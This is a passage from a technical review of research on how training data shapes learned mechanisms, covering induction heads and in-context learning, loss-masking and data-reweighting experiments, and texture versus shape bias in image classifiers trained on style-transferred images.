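loss = log [1 + (N − 1) e^(−z) + (L − N) e^(−z′)]

While c is zero, z and z′ are zero too, so changing a or b has no effect on the loss. At the start, the loss has a nonzero slope only with respect to c, with magnitude (L − N) / (L(2N + 1)), or about 0.04 for L = 32 and N = 8. As c slowly grows, b begins to affect the loss, and once b is above zero, a does too. Each increase makes the others more useful, and the loss falls steeply.

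This account predicts that the network will have trouble if it can't first learn to choose among the labels in the sequence, which is a simpler skill. Reddy removed that step by putting every label in every sequence, so that L = N and the starting slope of c is zero. Copying the right label would still have solved the task, but only two of six seeds learned to do it. The other four improved slowly and settled on a worse solution. A retraining experiment can therefore prevent a circuit from forming by removing an easier pattern that the network normally learns first, even if the finished circuit would still work on the altered data.

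### Breaking up parallel phrases in web text

Ordinary text rarely contains neat lists of items and labels. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, propose that models acquire in-context learning from phrases built on a similar template. In one example, a passage contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013".

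To find such pairs, they gave GPT-2 one training step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this helped it predict the last token of the later one:

strength = log p_after(last token | rest of phrase) − log p_before(last token | rest of phrase)

A large gain suggests that the phrases follow the same pattern. Training on 128 earlier phrases at a time saved computation, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with those from separate training steps.

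They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, altering between 5% and 20% of the data. Models trained on the altered data lost 51.1% of their in-context accuracy relative to models trained on the original text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by 1.5%. Accuracy here means the margin above guessing on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a list.

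Chen and colleagues continued training published GPT-2 models that could already learn from context. Their experiment therefore shows that the altered text weakens an existing ability, but not that the ability needs parallel phrases to form. In-context accuracy fell by 71% in the smallest model (from 17.3 to 5.1 points) and by 38% in the largest (from 38.7 to 24.0). Larger models may have kept more of what they learned earlier.

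Chen and colleagues put random tokens where a pattern would have predicted the right one. This is harsher than removing the pattern, because it penalizes the model for using it. They chose this method so that the models would unlearn what they already knew. Loss masking would have withheld the evidence without adding counterexamples, but it might have changed little in an already trained model. The random control raised accuracy in the two largest models (from 38.6 to 42.6 and from 38.7 to 41.2), so the average of 1.5% doesn't show how results differed between sizes.

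Other comparisons support this result. When trained directly on 128 examples of a task, the models did about equally well after either alteration, so they could still perform the tasks. Replacing tokens that depend on distant text but aren't part of a parallel structure reduced in-context accuracy by only 17.5%. In-context accuracy still fell by 37.9% when the alteration spared parallel pairs ending in the same two tokens, so literal repetition explains only part of the effect. Copying accuracy fell by 82% in that condition, even though the exact repetitions were still in the text.

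### How often repetition has to pay off

Aoyama and colleagues trained models from scratch and studied their induction heads directly. In one experiment, they selected 64-token passages of web text to vary the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens. A larger share made the induction heads stronger but did not significantly change when they formed. No induction heads formed when only 30% of passages had a repeated pair.

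They then separated two aspects of repetition. *Frequency*, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. *Reliability*, P_B, is how often a repeated token is followed by a token that also followed it earlier in the context. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.33. Only one of the three, the last "the", is followed by a word that followed it earlier, so the reliability is also 0.33.

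The researchers generated artificial text from the token-pair statistics of web text and imposed chosen values of frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence. They trained a two-layer model on each of 60 combinations and recorded its highest prefix-matching score. A formula fitted to the scores puts the boundary between weak and strong induction heads at

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

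If a tenth of the tokens are repeats, the required reliability is 0.156 × 0.1^(−0.378), or about 0.37. If half are repeats, it falls to about 0.20. The boundary isn't a sharp limit, because it marks where the predicted score is 0.5. When a tenth of the tokens were repeats, for instance, some heads formed at a reliability of 0.3.

Reliability matters more than frequency for forming induction heads. Repeated pairs make up 9% of tokens both when frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9 and when these values are swapped, but only the first combination produced induction heads. In the second, copying what came before would usually have been wrong.

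The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. According to the formula, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.30 to form at that frequency, yet they form in models trained on this text. This is probably due in part to the uneven repetition in natural text. Names and technical terms recur in fixed combinations, while "the" is followed by many different words, and some passages are far more repetitive than others. In the generated text, every token has the same rates, so an average taken from natural text may be a poor description of the parts from which models learn to copy.

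### When the heads form, and what is sufficient

Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads appear has two inputs. If each update uses B sequences of C tokens, the number of updates needed is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 574,000 / (6.0 × 73.5), or about 1,300 updates (170 million tokens). The three models trained with these settings formed the heads after about 970 updates on average, so the estimate was about a third too high. Across all 35 models, however, predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The formula may fail for very long contexts, where some models formed the heads later than expected.

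A final set of experiments used entirely artificial languages to test which properties are sufficient. In some languages, the next token depended on the current one, while in others the researchers drew each token independently and then imposed the repetitions. Some languages also had categories of words with similar continuations. Word frequencies were uniform, bell-shaped or skewed like those of real words.

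| Frequency and reliability | Languages in which induction heads formed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | None |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only the one with dependence between neighboring tokens, categories and skewed frequencies |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | All with dependence between neighboring tokens |

Frequent, reliable repetition and dependence between neighboring tokens were together sufficient in these tests. Skewed frequencies and categories mattered only near the boundary. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that models can learn from context when all characters are equally common, if enough sequences are bursty.

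These conclusions depend on the prefix-matching score. In models trained on highly repetitive languages without dependence between neighboring tokens, no head scored well, but some heads raised the probability of the right token. These models may copy in another way. Experiments that suppress copying during ordinary language-model training test more directly what the circuit contributes.

### In-context learning can fade

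Some of Chan and colleagues' models learned from context early in training and later relied on memorized labels instead. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In one of its tasks, a model sees colored balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the next color. The model can memorize the mix of colors in each urn or estimate the mix from the balls drawn so far, which also works for a new urn.

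Memorizing the training urns gives better predictions on them but is a more complex solution, especially when there are many urns. With few urns, models soon memorize them. With very many, they keep predicting from the balls in the sequence. In between, they start by predicting from the sequence and switch to memorization once its advantage, added up over enough training data, outweighs its complexity. The time before the switch grows faster than the number of urns.

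Reddy did not observe this fading in the small network and suggests that larger networks may slowly memorize a finite set of training examples. But when an ability does fade, testing only the final model can miss that it ever formed.

### From characters to photographs

Bratulić and colleagues tried making 90% of training sequences bursty with more complex data. This worked for handwritten characters but failed for everyday photographs, pictures of textures and recordings of electrical activity in the brain.

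They attribute the failure to the circuit's two heads depending on each other. The first head stores each image's content at its label, and a later head learns to match the final image to that content, so neither is useful without the other. Two drawings of the same letter are similar enough for matching to start easily, but two photographs of a chair may have little in common. When the sequence included exact copies of the final image, models learned from context on all three image collections and could then also match different pictures of new categories.

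This result limits the scope of Chan and colleagues' finding that variation within a class promotes in-context learning. Variation makes both memorizing and matching harder. With handwritten characters, it apparently hindered memorizing more than matching, but with photographs it made matching so hard that the circuit did not form.

Bratulić and colleagues found that a single exact copy was enough for in-context learning with handwritten characters, and that exact copies made the ability less likely to fade. They also conclude from this that burstiness isn't essential, but 90% of the sequences in the character experiment still contained the answer, so it showed only that the character doesn't need to be repeated three times. For brain recordings, combining copies with swapped labels raised accuracy on three new datasets, but only to 38%, 40% and 48%, where guessing gives 33%.

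### People trained on the same distributions

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) tested whether people respond to these statistics in the same way. The 530 participants saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to choose the right digit. The right digit was always three places clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Nobody told them this rule, so they could either discover it or memorize a digit for each picture.

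Four groups of 30 people trained with different values of α. When all pictures were equally common, participants scored 85.7% on new pictures, which required the rule, and 7.3% on familiar pictures whose answer was not in the ring, where guessing gives 10%. With α = 4, participants scored 17.0% on the new pictures and 97.4% on the familiar ones. Two-layer Transformers trained on an equivalent task showed the same reversal, which came near α = 1 for both people and Transformers.

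Almost no person or network learned both methods well at any single value of α, including 1. But when half of the trials came from the uniform distribution and half from one with α = 2, about 34% of people and 62% of Transformers did well on both tests. Learning both therefore seems to require some very common items and many rare ones, rather than the particular exponent found in language.

Training order affected people and networks differently. People who saw the varied trials first applied the rule to new pictures better than people who saw them last, and remembered familiar pictures just as well. Transformers learned whichever method suited the first half of training, then lost it during the second half.

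The participants had years of experience finding rules, while the networks started from random weights. The comparison can therefore show that varied data lead people to use a rule, but not how they acquired the ability to look for one. The method a learner adopts also depends on its architecture as well as the data. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also trained LSTMs and networks without attention or memory on the task, and these learned the training examples but not the rule. Other researchers have gotten both kinds of network to learn from context under particular conditions, so Transformers seem to have a stronger tendency to do so rather than a unique ability.

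## Suppressing or strengthening the induction circuit during training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning, including kinds more abstract than copying. If so, a model that never develops these heads should also do badly on tasks whose answer is not in the prompt. Part of their evidence was that, as the heads formed, the model's advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on a log-probability scale. One-layer models don't normally show this improvement, but they did when the architecture was changed so that a single layer could do the matching that induction heads rely on.

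Olsson and colleagues also described a rival explanation. At this point in training, a model may be learning to combine the work of different layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Induction heads and in-context learning would then appear together without either causing the other.

Ablating heads in a finished model can't show whether induction heads were needed earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found signs that some of the heads behind few-shot learning in finished models start out as induction heads. An induction head could therefore be a necessary stage of development and leave no trace in the finished network. Testing that requires training a model in which induction heads don't form.

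### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to suppress the induction circuit with loss masking. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if that token has already followed the same preceding token in the context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", it masks the second "cat" and the second "sat". The second "The" still counts towards the loss, because an induction head could not have predicted it.

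If U is the set of unmasked positions and |U| is their number, training lowers

L = −(1/|U|) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t in U

Şahin and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX masked 13.2 billion, or 31.7%. Since the loss is averaged over the remaining tokens, each of them counts about 1.5 times as much as before.

A control model trained with the same number of positions masked in each context, but chosen at random. After 5,000 updates, the models had to repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens. The baseline model got 93.7% right, the control 93.5%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. So the drop came from which tokens were masked rather than how many.

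In the baseline, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, after a sudden rise. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and it took 1,800 updates to reach that score.

Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress the circuit directly, but models still learned to copy as long as copying helped them predict the training data. When they added a penalty for prefix matching on the training text, the prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy because its heads attended one position away from the position the penalty covered. They also reset any head whose score passed 0.3 to random weights, but a small model trained this way ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

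### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

To test broader in-context learning, Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks that require producing something new, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's plural. Each prompt contained five solved examples. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. They therefore also ran a version that excluded examples with the right answer. The table shows average accuracy.

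| Tasks | Baseline | HAPAX | Baseline, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
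| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the standard version, HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. With the answer excluded, it did better on 26 of 28.

The second version exaggerates the advantage of HAPAX. In the sentiment task, a text is either positive or negative, so if the right label is excluded, all five examples have the wrong one. The baseline's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, but repeating a label that has appeared five times in a row is a reasonable guess. The HAPAX model had been trained only on tokens that such repetition fails to predict.

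The tasks on word forms and meanings are a fairer test, because excluding the answer hardly changes the scores. HAPAX got 78.2% right when turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and 76.6% on plurals, compared with 55.3% and 63.9% for the baseline. HAPAX also did better on translation, but both models did so poorly that this is weak evidence. On most tasks, accuracy was higher with five examples than with one, so the models were learning something from the prompt.

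With the answer excluded, both models began to improve at about the same time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sudden rise in induction heads has to precede the improvement. It also suggests that the measure Olsson and colleagues used mostly tracks copying. In the HAPAX model, the 500th token never became easier to predict than the 50th, and later in training it became harder. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the baseline's sudden improvement also disappeared.

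The main results come from one seed. Two more seeds, run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, showed the same pattern, with 8 and 9 heads above 0.8 in the baselines and 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models. At 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard version and the baseline scored 23.0%. The significance tests account for the random choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs. The three pairs of models at the smaller size give good support to the claim that broad in-context learning survives, but less to the claim that HAPAX improves it.

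Other heads may explain the survival. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe heads that copy whole words or concepts rather than single tokens. These heads work independently of ordinary induction heads and handle tasks such as word-by-word translation. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly. Şahin and colleagues found that concept-level heads developed about equally well with and without HAPAX.

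### What the masking rewards

HAPAX weakened the induction circuit but did not eliminate it. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below the baseline's, or about a third of the baseline level. That is probably more than the 13.3% measured after 5,000 updates. The experiment therefore can't show that broader in-context learning would develop in a model with no induction heads.

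A stricter version also masked near-repetitions, in which both tokens are similar to those in an earlier pair, removing 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis would predict this result, but one would also expect it from a model that lost half its training signal, and no control masked that many tokens at random. The damage was not uniform, since accuracy on translation rose to 7.9%.

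Some prefix matching may persist because half of the circuit consists of heads that attend to the previous token, which have other uses, such as helping a model assemble words from several tokens. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with such a head from a partly trained baseline and inserted it into the same network with its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded were among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training, so a few heads are apparently predisposed to prefix matching from the start.

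The masking rule itself also has a problem. If "The" was followed by "cat" earlier in the context and is followed by "cat" again, HAPAX masks the second "cat". So at every position that still counts toward the loss, any token that followed the current token earlier in the context is certain to be wrong. A model can lower its loss by finding the earlier occurrence, as an induction head does, and making the token that followed it *less* likely.

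The HAPAX models seem to have learned to suppress copying. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six suppressed the token that an induction head would promote, compared with two in the baseline. The model's ability to repeat ordinary text also declined over training. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports suppressing heads in GPT-2 too, so the mechanism is not unique to models trained with masking. Still, HAPAX compares a model rewarded for copying with one rewarded for not copying, so part of the HAPAX model's success on the 34 tasks may come from a tendency to avoid repeating earlier answers.

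A more neutral rule would mask every position at which the current token has occurred before, whether or not copying would succeed. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of tokens in a widely used collection of web text have already appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. The rule would therefore mask more than half the text and need a random control of the same size.

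Godey and Artzi's own method offers another way to reduce the need for induction heads. They added a component to the model's output that can point to an earlier token and copy it. The final prediction is

p = (1 − λ) p_model + λ p_copy

where the model sets λ for each token. These models relied on fewer induction heads, and copying improved. Unlike HAPAX, the added component doesn't penalize copying. Running the 34 tasks on such models would help show whether Şahin and colleagues' result depends on that penalty. Godey and Artzi did find better scores on a set of few-shot tasks with long prompts (28.3 against 20.7 for the standard architecture), but the new component may have produced some of the answers by copying.

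### Adding text to copy

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen the induction circuit by adding repeated sequences to ordinary training text. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. Total computation stayed the same, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

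In models with 130 million and 500 million parameters, the snippets made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers. In the billion-parameter model, the heads in early layers were stronger without the snippets. The snippets hardly changed average scores on standard benchmarks at any size. On tasks more like those of Şahin and colleagues, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone.

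Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Among the largest models, this lowered scores on these tasks by 19.5% in the model trained without snippets and 14.5% in the model trained with them. Ablating equally many random heads lowered scores by 4.0% and 2.6%. The model trained on snippets apparently used more heads for these tasks. These figures are noisy, since ablating random heads in the smallest baseline raised its score by 17%. The experiment provides no evidence that natural text contains too little repetition for the circuit to form, or that a stronger circuit leads to broader abilities.

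### Choosing data by its effect on the circuit

Şahin and colleagues chose their tokens based on what they knew about induction heads. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead use measurements of a trained network to calculate which data to change. Their central quantity, the *susceptibility*, estimates how much some aspect of the network's internal structure would respond to a small shift in the training data. Influence functions similarly estimate how a model's predictions would respond to changes in the training data.

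To measure the structure of one attention head, Wang and Murfet vary its weights at random around their trained values and record how much the average loss rises. If it hardly rises, the network places few constraints on that head. The susceptibility of the head to a particular token is

χ = −Cov(rise in average loss, loss on this token − average loss)

where Cov is the covariance over the random variations. It is far from zero if the token's loss changes in step with the average loss as the head's weights vary.

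Putting the values for all heads and tokens in a table χ gives

dμ = χ dh

where dh is a small change in how much weight each token has in training, and dμ is the resulting change in the structural measurements. To produce a chosen change in structure, one solves this equation in the other direction:

dh = χ† dμ_target

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. Using it gives the smallest change in the data that would have the desired effect. Wang and Murfet call this procedure patterning.

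The experiment used a Transformer with two layers of eight heads and 3 million parameters. One of the main patterns in the model's susceptibilities linked the induction circuit to repeated pairs of tokens, especially rare technical terms after their first appearance. The researchers multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each weight.

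Almost no induction heads formed with a weight of 0. Models with the normal weight of 1 typically had one and sometimes two. Weights of 2 and 4 made the heads form earlier and match more strongly, and models with a weight of 4 often had three. All the altered weights made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the weight of 0 had the largest effect.

This is good evidence that repeated pairs drive the formation of induction heads, and the graded response makes it stronger than a simple removal would. But Wang and Murfet had no control that reweighted other tokens, and setting the weight to 0 also somewhat changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The calculation took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, and it picked out roughly the tokens that HAPAX finds with a one-line rule. It would be more useful for structures whose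 source nobody can guess.

### Two rules for matching brackets

In Wang and Murfet's second experiment, small Transformers had to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested, like "(()())". The training data contained no sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an invalid order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that compares counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

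To decide which examples to add, Wang and Murfet relied on a result from Bayesian statistics. It concerns a number λ, the local learning coefficient, which is low if the weights can vary in many ways without making a solution worse. If two solutions A and B fit n training examples equally well, then approximately

log(P_A / P_B) = (λ_B − λ_A) log n

where P_A and P_B are their probabilities given the data. The solution with the lower λ is more probable. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and Wang and Murfet treat the connection as a hypothesis. If it holds, adding examples that raise λ for one rule should make networks more likely to learn the other.

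They measured the susceptibility of λ to 1,024 training examples, in networks that had learned each rule, and looked for the largest differences. Two types stood out:

- **Almost nested** sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. More of them should raise λ for the nesting rule.
- **Almost equal** sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones. More of them should raise λ for the counting rule.

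Both rules reject both types of sequence, so neither type gives a network evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet replaced part of the training data with sequences of one type or the other and trained 100 networks on each version, using ten seeds and ten data orders.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | 0.004 |
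| More almost equal sequences | 0.497 |

With more almost nested sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. The effect of the almost equal sequences is smaller but probably real. The mean score rose by 0.187, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.07 even if every network scored exactly 0 or 1. This standard error assumes that the 100 networks are independent, which they may not be, since they share seeds in groups of ten. The new sequences also appeared in two or four copies each, but repetition alone can't explain why the two alterations had opposite effects.

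To check the theory, Wang and Murfet measured λ on the altered data. As predicted, the almost nested sequences raised λ substantially for networks that checked nesting and hardly at all for those that counted. The almost equal sequences were predicted to raise λ for the counting rule, but λ fell for both kinds of network, and much further for those that checked nesting. The nesting rule gained its advantage because it became simpler, not because counting became more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method based on infinitesimal shifts. Both predictions would have seemed correct if they had looked only at the accuracy of the retrained networks.

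## Retraining vision models on style-transferred images

More than one rule gives the right answer on ordinary photographs, as with Wang and Murfet's bracket sequences. A cat's outline and its fur nearly always appear together, so an image classifier could learn to recognize cats by either. The common view was that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) learned the outline, with early layers detecting edges and later layers combining them into parts such as ears and wheels, and then into whole objects. In a CNN, each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every position in the image.

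CNNs could still classify images after researchers scrambled the overall arrangement, and they did badly on sketches, which have outlines but almost no surface detail. These findings didn't fit the view that CNNs recognize objects mainly by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed that CNNs rely mainly on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or skin. They tested this, then tried to change that reliance by retraining the networks.

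### A cat with elephant skin

People were much better than CNNs at recognizing silhouettes and edge drawings. But the CNNs had trained only on photographs and tend to fail on any unfamiliar kind of image, so this is weak evidence about whether they rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which look more natural but have two possible answers, one based on shape and the other on texture. For example, a style-transfer program combined a photograph of a cat with one of elephant skin to make a cat shape with an elephant's texture. They made 1,280 such images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories. All four CNNs in the study had classified every source photograph correctly.

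If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

For example, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, named the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The remaining 39.9% of its answers matched neither and don't affect the score.

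The score therefore doesn't measure how often a network recognizes anything. A network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A higher score also doesn't always mean that a network uses shape more. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell how far an image had been rotated, then fitted a new classifier on top, its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. But shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%, and most of the change came from texture answers, which fell from 48.2% to 29.8%.

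In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, ten people had an average shape bias of 95.9%. The four CNNs, all trained on ImageNet photographs, scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. A CNN trained on a different collection, Open Images, was similarly biased towards texture.

### Giving every photograph the style of a painting

To find out whether the preference came from the training data, Geirhos and colleagues made an altered corpus called Stylized-ImageNet. They gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting, picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The method passes both pictures through a trained network and adjusts the photograph's activations one channel at a time, where a channel is the output of one filter at every position. If the channel has mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for the photograph, and μ_p and σ_p for the painting, each activation x becomes

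x′ = σ_p (x − μ_c) / σ_c + μ_p

The formula keeps the places where a channel is stronger or weaker than average, which largely preserves the contours of objects. It replaces the channel's overall level and contrast, which carry much of the information about color and fine pattern. A second network then turns the result back into an image, in which a lemur, for example, keeps its outline but has brushstrokes instead of fur.

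Stylized images still have texture, but it no longer predicts the category. This resembles Yao and colleagues' corpus in which every dative appeared in both orders. Style transfer also removes the original colors, so it changes more than texture.

The table shows how often the right category was among ResNet-50's five best guesses.

| Training images | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
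|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |

Features learned from photographs transferred poorly to stylized images, while the reverse transfer worked well. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network that can use only patches 9 pixels wide. It reached 70.0% on ImageNet but 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, which confirms that small patches are not enough to classify stylized images.

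Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers made the test images with a different style-transfer method, so the network couldn't have scored well just by learning the artifacts of one program.

However, according to the appendix, Geirhos and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, rather than from random weights, because this gave better results. The earlier training may therefore have contributed to the 82.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The jump in shape bias shows that new data can reverse an existing preference, but it does not directly show what a network would learn if it never saw a natural texture.

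### New features or a new weighting of old ones?

Retraining may have created shape features that the ordinary network lacked, or the ordinary network may already have had them and retraining only increased their influence on the answer.

Hermann and colleagues fitted linear probes to frozen ImageNet-trained networks to predict the shape and texture categories of cue-conflict images. Using the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50, probes identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%, where guessing gives 6.25%. The network's own answer matched the shape in only 16.3% of the images. In AlexNet, an older CNN, probes identified shape more often than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). The convolutional layers therefore contained information about shape, and some of it was lost in the layers closest to the output.

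But a probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors. Probes on untrained networks identified all three properties at better than chance, with color the easiest and texture the hardest. Training a network to classify one property made that property easier for probes to identify, unless their accuracy was already at its maximum. It also partly suppressed the other two properties, which became harder to identify, though probes still did better than chance.

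When shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly, the networks mainly represented shape, the opposite of what happens with ImageNet. In each pair of properties that Hermann and Lampinen tested, the trained networks mainly represented the one that had been easier to read out before training. CNNs therefore don't have a fixed bias toward texture, and their bias seems to depend partly on which property is easier to extract from the particular images.

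In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet. They showed each network pairs of images that shared either an object or a texture. A unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to the same object in two textures, and a unit that encodes texture should respond similarly to different objects in the same texture. From the correlations between responses to paired images, they estimated how many of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's final stage encode each property.

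| Training images | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 |

The share of shape units changed noticeably only in the last two of the network's five stages. In the final stage, it was 17.0% after training on ImageNet and 26.2% after training on Stylized-ImageNet. If these were Geirhos and colleagues' published networks, the early stages may simply have kept their ImageNet weights. But Islam and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, and the number of shape units in the final stage again grew faster and further on stylized images.

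A network with more shape units doesn't necessarily encode more information about shape. Islam and colleagues trained a small network to mark an object's pixels using only the frozen activations of ResNet-50. On ordinary photographs, the average overlap with the correct area was 79.8% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 76.4% for one trained on stylized images and 58.0% for an untrained one. The ImageNet network therefore already encoded outlines at least as well as the stylized-image network. On stylized photographs, the ImageNet network's score fell to 45.7%, while the stylized-image network scored 60.3%. Retraining mainly reduced how much an unfamiliar surface interfered with finding the outline.

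Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested the reweighting explanation more directly in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They froze all the filters in an ImageNet-trained network and used stylized images to adjust only the scale and offset of each channel. The network then classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, up from 63. A network with all its weights trained on stylized images, and then on stylized and ordinary images together, classified 144 by shape, so most of the increase was possible without new filters.

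This doesn't quite prove that the old features were sufficient, because rescaling an early channel changes the input to every later layer, which may then compute something new. Hermann and Lampinen cite work in which adjusting only these scales and offsets in an untrained network produced surprisingly high accuracy. Together, the experiments suggest that stylized images mostly increase the influence of shape information that ordinary training already provides, and strengthen that information in the last stages.

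### Cropping, blur and noise

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet's photographs cause the texture bias. Hermann and colleagues traced part of it to how the training program prepares those photographs. The usual program cuts out a random rectangle, which may cover as little as 8% of the picture, and scales it to a standard size. Such a crop may show plenty of a cat's fur but only part of its outline. When they always used the center of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tried.

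They then randomly distorted the colors, blurred the images and added noise. The changes in the table are cumulative.

| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Color distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Each distortion more frequent | 55.2% | 72.0% |
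| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

This time the score reflects a real increase in shape answers, from 11.7% to 38.3%, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. A network can therefore learn to classify more by shape than by texture without being trained on stylized images.

Architecture and training objective mattered less. A network that used attention instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a similar CNN. A contrastive method, of the type Lee and colleagues used to model chicks, gave 37.0%. But ordinary training with labels gave 40.4% when the images were distorted in the same way, so the distortions probably explain the contrastive method's advantage. These results support the claim that the training data determine the preference, as long as "data" means the images the network receives after any distortion.

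### Whether shape makes a network more robust

Geirhos and colleagues also found that the network trained on stylized images was more accurate under noise, changes in contrast, and every other distortion they tried except blur, though it had never trained on any of them. They attributed the improvement to the network's reliance on shape, since noise can easily disturb a texture but leaves an outline fairly intact.

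The paper's appendix reports a less favorable result on ImageNet-C, a standard test with 15 kinds of image corruption. The error score was 76.7 for the ordinary network and 77.3 for the one trained only on stylized images, so a strong shape bias brought no overall benefit. Training on both ordinary and stylized images lowered the error to 69.3.

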